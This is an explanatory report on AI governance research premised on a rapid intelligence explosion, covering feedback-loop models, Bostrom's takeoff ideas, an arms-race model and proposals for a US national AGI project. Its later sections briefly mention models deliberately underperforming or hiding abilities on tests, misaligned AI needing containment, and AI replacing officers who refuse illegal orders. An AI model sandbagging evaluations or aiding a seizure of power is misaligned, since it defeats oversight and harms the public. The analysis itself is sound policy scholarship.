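# Governance research agendas premised on a rapid intelligence explosion

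## The idea of an intelligence explosion and what it asks of governance research

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that capabilities rise far faster than human researchers could raise them. None has happened yet, but part of AI governance research (the study of the laws, institutions and agreements through which societies steer AI) assumes that one may come within a few years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the prospect as years of advances squeezed into months or less, and they want governments to prepare for it urgently. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a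 field still divided over whether and when an intelligence explosion can happen.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ on how skilled those humans are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the median human. Two people who forecast "AGI by 2030" can therefore be predicting systems with quite different abilities.

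Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The DeepMind group uses a stricter definition than most, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people mean it to pursue. The subject worries people because a system can be both very capable and badly aligned.

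Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). More compute generally produces better AI, but so do better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Genewein and colleagues put the recent yearly gains at roughly 1.5-fold from better hardware per dollar, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from algorithms, which multiply to roughly tenfold a year. The algorithmic gains matter most for what follows because they don't require new factories.

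Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

### Good's argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good developed the idea from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, and published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

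Good called this first machine the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. But Good also thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

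Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step that Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Progress can still become very slow even if every system builds a better one. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, smarter machines may spend longer and longer on smaller and smaller gains. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't cover the size of the steps or the time between them. Showing that machines would improve each other quickly requires an account of how fast research gets harder.

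### A toy model of the feedback loop

Most recent work on the intelligence explosion looks at the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the better AI improves them again, without needing more chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish this loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it increases chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and they expect AI to automate it first.

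Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example of how such an explosion might unfold. A fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only when the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

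A single number captures this. Let r be the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever put into the field. Let AI do all the research, and count software performance so that doubling it doubles the effective workforce. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies that effort by 2^(1/r).
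2. Because cumulative effort grows by this same factor each time, the new work needed for each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the work needed for the last one.
3. Twice as many researchers are now doing that work, so the time needed is 2^(1/r) divided by 2, or **2^(1/r − 1)** times as long as before.

With a first doubling of 12 months, three values of r give three very different histories.

| r | Each doubling takes | Successive doublings (months) | Software gain after three years |
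|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | about 64-fold |
| 1 | equally long | 12, 12, 12 … | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48 … | 4-fold |

The dividing line is r = 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a fuller model, with separate returns for the two kinds of improvement, and finds the same threshold. Most published estimates of r for real AI research are above 1, but they are based on limited data.

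For r = 2, the shrinking intervals add up to about 41 months, at which point software performance in the model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual interpretation is that the model stops describing reality sometime before then, and that the interesting question is how much performance has improved by the time it does.

Software progress can also be worryingly fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI starts the process with a doubling time of one month and r is only 0.7, software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year before the slowdown becomes obvious. The starting speed can matter as much as r, at least over the period a government would care about.

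### What the model leaves out

The toy model holds the stock of chips fixed, though in practice it would probably keep growing and add to progress. The model also leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Whether experiments have to grow that way is unsettled. The same group says that shortages of training data and tasks that resist automation could also slow progress. The toy model has no such tasks, because it assumes that AI does all the research from the first day. It also treats ten researchers working for a month as equal to one working for ten months. Real researchers duplicate each other's work, and allowing for that moves every case somewhat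 closer to steady exponential growth.

Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. A training run can take three months or more, and a better algorithm doesn't help the next round of research until somebody has trained a model with it. In the r = 2 case, the fifth doubling takes just three months, so training time would start to limit growth at about that point. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a matching result for their own version of the loop, in which any fixed delay, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. This is less comforting than it first sounds, because with r above 1, growth in their delayed model is still faster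 than any exponential.

A deeper gap is that the model treats better software only as more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as a "doubling" if it helps research as much as twice the copies would. This keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves open how hard such gains are to find. Ord regards the copies-only model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming cleverer.

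*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a fuller model, and its results fall between the views of sceptics and those of people who expect an extreme takeoff. It projects a significant extra acceleration in AI progress at about the time AI surpasses top human scientists. Its authors say that much of the result depends on guesswork and subjective judgement.

### Soon and fast are different claims

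The toy model starts when AI takes over AI research, and r does not affect whether that happens in 2027 or 2060. The claim that AGI will arrive soon is about timelines, while the claim that superintelligence will follow quickly is about takeoff. People often confuse the two, partly because those who believe one tend to believe the other.

Full-time forecasters treat when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve as separate questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates both and uses defined milestones for its timelines. One milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI's work on its own improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be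 more than a decade away. A reader could accept either of these judgements and reject the other.

The challenge for governance depends on both when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is. If AGI came in 2028 and takeoff lasted twenty years, today's officials would have to deal with it, but they could pass a law, watch it fail and pass a better one. If AGI came in 2050 and takeoff lasted six months, governments would have decades to prepare but almost no chance to correct anything once takeoff began. The agendas covered here mostly assume the hard combination, in which AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast. The two assumptions are linked because AI that speeds up AI research would bring AGI nearer and could then shorten takeoff, but evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other. The case for training AI specialists for government this year depends mainly on short timelines,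 while the case for an emergency plan that officials can trigger within days depends mainly on fast takeoff.

### How the assumption changes the questions

Regulators normally learn by trial and error. A compute-based rule, for example, might require developers to test any system whose training exceeds a set number of operations. On a slow path, the main question is where to put that threshold, and a regulator can move it every few years. In the r = 2 case, software improves 64-fold in three years. If those gains apply to training as well as to running AI, a developer could then use a sixty-fourth of the compute to build a system that would once have triggered the test. Eth and Davidson conclude that governments would need to follow companies' research progress directly and evaluate the strongest models in use inside them. The main question then becomes what an inspector should examine, and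 the inspector needs legal access before the acceleration starts. Chan and colleagues make the general point that safeguards can take years to set up.

Speed can also reduce the number of actors who matter. In the r = 2 case, a rival three months behind the leader trails by a quarter of a doubling in the first year. By the time the leader completes its fifth doubling, the same three-month lag equals a full doubling. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, whereas one that also needed new chips and factories would spread power across many countries and industries. A researcher who expects concentration will spend less time on competition among suppliers and more on who may give orders to the leading company's systems and who could refuse them. This inference is weaker than the one about trial and error, because rivals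 can copy the leader, and Chan and colleagues allow that the spread of capabilities might preserve existing checks on power.

Some early decisions may also stick. AI companies publish model specs, documents that set out how their systems should behave, and generally treat them as provisional. James Tillman, in a piece in Forethought's *Our research*, argues that training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations could all keep today's choices in place. If takeoff is slow, a poor default goes through many revisions before the systems become very powerful, but if it is fast, a rule written for a chatbot may end up governing something far more capable. The drafter therefore has to ask whether the rule would be acceptable there too. Inertia also builds up when progress is slow, so this concern depends less than the others on an explosion.

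### Research agendas built on the premise

A research agenda is a list of the questions a group considers most worth answering, with reasons for prioritising some over others. It guides what people study, whom organisations hire and what funders support. When MacAskill and Moorhouse announced *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they said it set the high-level agenda for what Forethought, a non-profit research group, was likely to work on. Forethought now lists 82 pieces of research, on questions ranging from whether data shortages would slow an explosion to whether the first country to expand into space could shut out the rest. Few of these would seem urgent to someone who expected AI to improve gradually over fifty years.

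Groups that accept much of this premise have proposed opposing responses. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did much of the early work, when advanced AI still looked distant to most people. Later writers proposed a national AGI project, so that a government would reach the technology first and keep it secure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development and an "Off Switch", its name for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Others have drafted phased plans to prohibit or delay superintelligence. Forethought concentrates on what it calls grand challenges, developments whose handling significantly changes how well the future goes, such as AI-enabled coups and the treatment of digital minds. Many of these challenges would remain even if alignment succeeded.

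## Early work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, with three years of initial funding from the technology author James Martin. Its small staff first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), an insider's history that he admits is not unbiased. They later turned to existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on those risks, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers on AI governance took much of their vocabulary from it.

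### Takeoff speed and the value of being first

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. On that scale, the "fast" takeoff assumed in most current agendas is a moderate one. The difference matters because governments could pass emergency laws during a two-year takeoff but not a two-day one.

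He described the speed with a simple ratio:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If human engineers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the system does the engineering instead, and optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance leads to exponential growth. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence again rises by the same amount each year. Newer models use the number r to describe much the same balance between workforce and difficulty.

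Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system's intelligence, to rise steeply. A promising project would attract people and money, and after a point he called the crossover, most of the improvement would come from the system itself. He also thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, might be low around human level, because a new system could quickly take over more hardware or read the whole internet.

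Some participants in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion doubted that such easy gains would still be available, since developers would surely have used them already to get the system to human level. This objection has held up well for gains from reading, at least, because developers trained large language models on much of the internet's text long before those models could do most human work. It doesn't refute the argument about optimization power. But one participant complained that Bostrom gave no figures for the crossover, and no good reason why a single project would come to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needed to improve. His equation can't supply those figures, because it has no unit of intelligence. Later modellers got further by counting doublings of software efficiency, which researchers can at least try to measure.

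Takeoff speed matters politically because it affects whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all others. A lead of a few months is a bigger advantage in a faster takeoff. So if Bostrom was right that takeoff could be fast, much depended on who came first and how careful they were.

Bostrom conjectured that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible, including dangerous ones, though they have some choice about the order. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For AI, that means solving alignment before anyone can build a superintelligence. The principle would make sense in a slow takeoff too, but in a fast one nobody would have time to build a missing safeguard afterwards.

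### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition to be first affects caution. They assumed that the first true AI will be extremely powerful and that only the winner's precautions matter. The model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
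- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing its safety level alone.

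If two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, and team A has a capability of 1.6 while team B has 1.2, the outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose complete safety. If one team cut its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut would add a full point of risk. The gain and the loss are equal, so the team has no reason to cut.

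If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this case is half that capability. A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both teams know everything, A can see that it leads by 0.4. B regards A's success as no better than a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.2. To match that score, A has to cut its safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%. Halving the enmity would let A keep its safety at 0.8.

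Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk here because each of the five expects to win only a fifth of the time. Cutting corners improves a team's chances as much as before, but that team is less likely to be the one whose AI then fails. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, however, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then likely to be so capable that it doesn't need to cut corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they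 know only their own or everyone's. When enmity is below its maximum and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capabilities is safer than knowing only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging teams and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage. They also found that knowing how close a rival is can be dangerous, but this is harder to apply, because rivals who want to agree on safety standards need to check on each other. They acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The teams in their model cannot make binding agreements, so the model doesn't show whether the benefits of verification would outweigh the danger.

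The percentages also depend on a very simplified model of competition. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, one commenter pointed out that developers may need some safety just to make their AI work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The winner-takes-all assumption matters even more, because if takeoff is slow, the second team still has a valuable product and everyone may be able to learn from the first team's accident.

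### Openness and the terms of a good outcome

Bostrom returned to the problem of information in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Open research lets more people contribute and narrows the gap between leaders and everyone else, but it can also spread dangerous capabilities. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, and that most kinds of openness would benefit society in the short term. Sharing source code and scientific results worried him more, because it could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer that leads by a week rather than a year may not risk the delay of taking precautions. This argument concerns the last stage before advanced AI, and it is much weaker if no single stage decides the outcome.

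In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked what policies should aim for if superintelligence is coming. They listed desiderata, or features of a good path, rather than describing one ideal world. These include AI safety, universal benefit, continuity with existing arrangements, the ability to act quickly, and "conditional stabilization", which roughly means being able to impose control over dangerous technology if the world would otherwise face catastrophe. Dafoe later saw a tension in such lists between security and autonomy, since the controls that prevent a catastrophe may also restrict people's freedom and nations' sovereignty.

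They argued that people might agree today to share gains that the eventual winners would refuse to share later, because nobody yet knows who will own the wealth that advanced AI creates. Giving up a share of an enormous fortune would also reduce its owner's welfare only slightly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed a similar idea into the "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI beyond the companies that build it. This bargain requires a very large windfall, but the windfall could build up over decades.

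### Dafoe's research agenda

According to Sandberg, the institute's researchers had concluded by 2017 that solving AI safety technically might not be enough, because people would still have to develop and deploy the safe systems. Dafoe, a political scientist, joined that year to set up a governance programme. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said almost a dozen people were working on the problem.

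Allan Dafoe set out research questions for the field in *AI Governance* (2018). It opens with a scenario in which, a year from now, a leading lab realises that with a big push it could build AI with superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion and perhaps AI research itself. Dafoe asks what the lab, governments and others should do. Only a minority expected such rapid progress at the time. In the survey he cites, the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25% within two decades.

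However, only part of Dafoe's agenda depended on that scenario. He defined its subject as "transformative AI", meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, whether or not it is superintelligent. He also made the speed and breadth of progress the first research question, and cited sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano alongside Bostrom. One reason he took sudden progress seriously was that training a system can take far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has just finished training could use the same chips to run thousands of copies.

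Dafoe's other questions depend on takeoff speed to very different degrees. He assessed some of these dependencies himself, and the rest follow from the logic of each question.

| Question | Does it depend on a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|
| In what order will AI capabilities arrive? | No. It loses most of its point if they all arrive at once. |
| How will AI affect inequality, jobs and public opinion? | No. Dafoe thought it less relevant if AGI came within ten years. |
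| Will AI surveillance and weapons strengthen dictators? | No. Narrow systems could do this. |
| How will countries compete for AI industries? | No. It matters most before AI brings a military advantage. |
| Could a modest lead become decisive? | Largely, though a military first-strike advantage could have the same effect. |
| How can rivals avoid or end a race? | Partly. Slow races can be dangerous too, but a fast takeoff leaves less time to negotiate. |
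| Which global institutions should control advanced AI? | No, but a fast takeoff would require an answer in advance. |

Most of the agenda therefore remains useful if takeoff is slow, though the priorities change. A researcher who expects gradual progress has good reason to study labour markets and industrial policy first, while one who expects an intelligence explosion would start with races and emergency control.

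Dafoe questioned a conclusion from the institute's earlier work, that races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He called it plausible but asked whether it was robust, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. He also described four kinds of international body that might end a race. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, and a third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control advanced AI directly, as American planners proposed in 1946 for dangerous nuclear materials. That proposal failed, and Dafoe later co-wrote a study of the lessons of its failure for AI governance.

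### What the early work saw and missed

Imagining powerful AI helped these researchers notice problems that were easy to overlook in the systems of 2018. Researchers still published most basic AI work then, but Dafoe asked when the field would stop being open. He also pointed out that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of soldiers, whose refusal has historically checked rulers. Neither concern depends on an intelligence explosion, but people who expected one had a reason to think about both early.

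The focus on extreme outcomes had drawbacks. Dafoe's agenda gives ordinary regulation and public opinion a single paragraph between them, much of it about the risk that a frightened public will push governments into overreacting. He called ideal global governance the least developed part of both the document and the field. Sandberg says the institute concentrated on dangers from AI systems themselves and did less work on malicious users, although it co-produced an influential report on misuse in 2018. Critics now add that talk of a race can encourage one, a warning Dafoe himself cited.

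Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer at the institute, raised one of the sharpest objections in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that much safety research relied too heavily on imagining a single agent pursuing its own goals, and that companies could get most of the benefits from many specialised AI services with less risk. Sandberg credits him with anticipating much of what followed with language models, but that credit needs some qualification because developers have since worked hard to turn those models into agents.

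The institute grew to about 40 people before the pandemic, but its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy deteriorated. The faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of a £13.3 million grant went unspent. Dafoe's programme left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames university bureaucracy for much of this, but also says he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics. By the time the institute closed, AI companies and government agencies were working on its once-marginal topics, as it noted in its closing statement. Forethought, also based in Oxford, is one of its clearest intellectual successors.

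Bostrom's emphasis has shifted more than once. In a 2003 paper he argued that, if all future lives count, reducing existential risk matters far more than reaching a great future quickly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he looked beyond AI and suggested that some level of technology might devastate civilisation unless the world coordinates to prevent it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers instead what would be best for people alive today, many of whom will die of ageing and disease if superintelligence comes late. For them, he finds, even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. This is compatible with his 2003 argument, which counted all future lives. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In the race model, a leader with close rivals would find that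 pause very hard to take.

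## Proposals for a national AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US can secure a lead long enough to pause for safety only if its government brings the leading AI companies into one national effort, which he calls "The Project". According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before his essays brought the idea into the mainstream.

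### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner starts by counting tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the hardware used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he judges that OpenAI's models went from a preschooler's abilities in 2019 to a smart high-school student's in 2023. He expected two or three more tenfold increases from hardware and about two from algorithms by the end of 2027, or 10,000 to 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or letting models use abilities they already have, for example by giving a chatbot tools. If a similar increase in compute brought a similar jump in ability, models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

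Some data support the compute figures, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an impression. The next 100,000-fold increase may not improve ability as much as the last one did. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the 2027 date relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The technical forecasts have held up fairly well since then. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to May 2026, most of them had come true, gained support or stayed on track.

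The second step is automated AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, while a leading lab employs a few hundred. He treats this as roughly a million times more research effort but assumes that it makes algorithmic progress only ten times faster, so that a decade of progress would take a year. This is less extreme than it sounds, because if the pace of progress scales as a power of research effort, an exponent of one sixth is enough.

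But the calculation works only if AI companies are limited mainly by a shortage of researchers. Aschenbrenner accepts that the companies also need chips for experiments, and calls this need the most important bottleneck. He thinks automated researchers could still get ten times more out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, predicting results and testing ideas on small models first. His friend James Bradbury asked him why, if extra effort helps so much, tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. Academics' lack of chips could explain this, but so could their lack of access to the labs' unpublished methods, so the comparison doesn't settle how much chips matter.

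The third step concerns theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says his greatest fear is that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start one of its own. He worries as much about the theft of algorithmic secrets, unpublished techniques for training models more efficiently, which he thinks could be equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute. When he wrote, Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance of withstanding attacks by the most capable states. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the odds below 10% would take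 something close to a government project.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects officials to realise in about 2026 or 2027 that superintelligence is close, and to respond as abruptly as they did to Covid. The AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028 and to produce superintelligence by 2030.

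Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls the project "the only sane" option. He doesn't trust company bosses to command what he expects to be the world's most powerful weapon, and he thinks competing companies won't slow down for safety unless someone makes them all do so. He allows that ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed more slowly. His case for a national project, unlike the case for better security, therefore depends heavily on a fast takeoff.

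### What the US government has done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition is closer to what this report calls superintelligence.

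The US government didn't follow the recommendation, which Axios (2025) contrasted with the light-touch approach to AI companies that the Trump administration and Congress preferred. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright did borrow its language in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites his remark as an example of how far the nuclear analogy has spread.

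The closest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy runs, but its purpose is very different. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the first projects' fields as energy, basic science and national security. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, and *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described its goal as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Despite that wording, the awards are grants for applying AI to research and don't put the government in charge of the companies that build the most advanced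 models.

The budgets also differ greatly. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million in new project awards that October. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, which would now be roughly $100 billion a year, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. That is more than 600 times the October awards, though those awards were only one round of funding.

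By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the companies had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions in spending. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to start such a project. In October, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take them over, but from the left, objecting to oligarchs controlling a technology that threatens people's jobs and freedom. Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to 2028, so his political forecast could still come true.

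### How much a national project could buy

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that an American project with spending at the level of Apollo's peak could pay for about 27 million AI chips and a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, according to a summary in the newsletter Projects of AI. That would be around 10^29 operations, based on the estimates of GPT-4's training compute that Aschenbrenner cites. Electricity would be the main constraint. In Epoch AI's scenario, the government invokes the Defense Production Act to build power plants faster.

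Aschenbrenner expected companies alone to reach 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's project would be 10 to 100 times larger than that, or two to four years of growth at the trend he used. This is a substantial advantage, but companies might reach the same scale a few years later anyway. Private spending has also grown greatly. The New Atlantis notes that Stargate, a private data-centre venture, already had commitments of around $100 billion a year. The case for government involvement therefore has to rest more on security and control than on money.

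### The research questions

Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had worked out how to run the national AGI project he was predicting. Barnett and Scher (2025) have since listed many of the questions about how to run one in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, even though they work at MIRI and oppose such a project.

**Measuring the lead.** A government that plans to stay ahead of China has to know how far ahead it is. Tests of Chinese models may understate their abilities, because a developer can hide some of them behind a password and a model can deliberately do badly. Nobody has a reliable way to establish the most a model can do. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking chip production and smuggling, watching whether leading scientists stop publishing, and perhaps detecting training runs from their effect on the local power grid. Leads in chips and algorithms need separate estimates,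 because espionage can eliminate a lead in algorithms very quickly.

Lawyers would have to work out whether the government could compel AI companies to merge into a national project or would need to persuade them with money, chips and help with security. Historians could study how earlier nationalisations went. Someone would also have to decide whether the project should have one team or several, since competing teams might catch each other's mistakes. Barnett and Scher think this work is worth doing early, because a government that starts during an intelligence explosion will have to rush.

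**Securing weights and secrets.** Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes data centres with no outside connections, military guards, constant monitoring of staff and approval from several people before anyone runs code. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), protecting weights from foreign states requires an unprecedented level of security. RAND, a US research organisation, explains that techniques are even harder to protect because they are spread across documents, code, conversations and people's memories. Security measures slow research because staff have to wait for permission to run experiments and cannot use some tools. Aschenbrenner would accept a 10% slowdown to keep the remaining 90% out of rivals' hands. Much of the plan depends on whether the slowdown would be 10% or 50%, which is an empirical question.

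Aschenbrenner wants the project to use some of its lead to work on safety. The faster AI research moves, the more progress a rival can make during a delay. If research runs at ten times its normal pace, a three-month delay lets a rival that has reached the same stage make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. The project could delay that long and stay ahead if its lead were one or two years, but not if it were only one or two months.

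The project would also need to decide how to use the time. Barnett and Scher ask which safety experiments researchers could prepare now for automated scientists to carry out later. They also want a plan for when the project should stop. One version would require developers to show first that a model is incapable of serious harm, then that they could contain it if it tried to cause harm, then that it is aligned, and finally that people can safely defer to it. This work would help any developer of advanced AI, including a private one.

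### Seven hurdles

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US national project could fail. Setting them beside Aschenbrenner's answers shows where his plan is weakest.

| Hurdle | Aschenbrenner's answer | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| The US lead is too small | Pool talent and chips, and stop theft | He concedes that China may build power and data centres faster |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Tight security, then a nonproliferation regime | Techniques are hard to contain |
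| War | Defend data centres and offer to share benefits | Rivals may strike before they trust the offer |
| Progress hits hardware or software limits | Automated researchers use chips far better | Nobody has tested this at the scale he assumes |
| The AI is misaligned | Spend part of the lead on safety | Nobody knows how long alignment will take |
| Superintelligence gives no decisive advantage | Even a lead of months could decide a war | Nuclear forces might still survive to retaliate |
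| The project is badly governed or seizes power | Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders | AI could replace the people who refuse |

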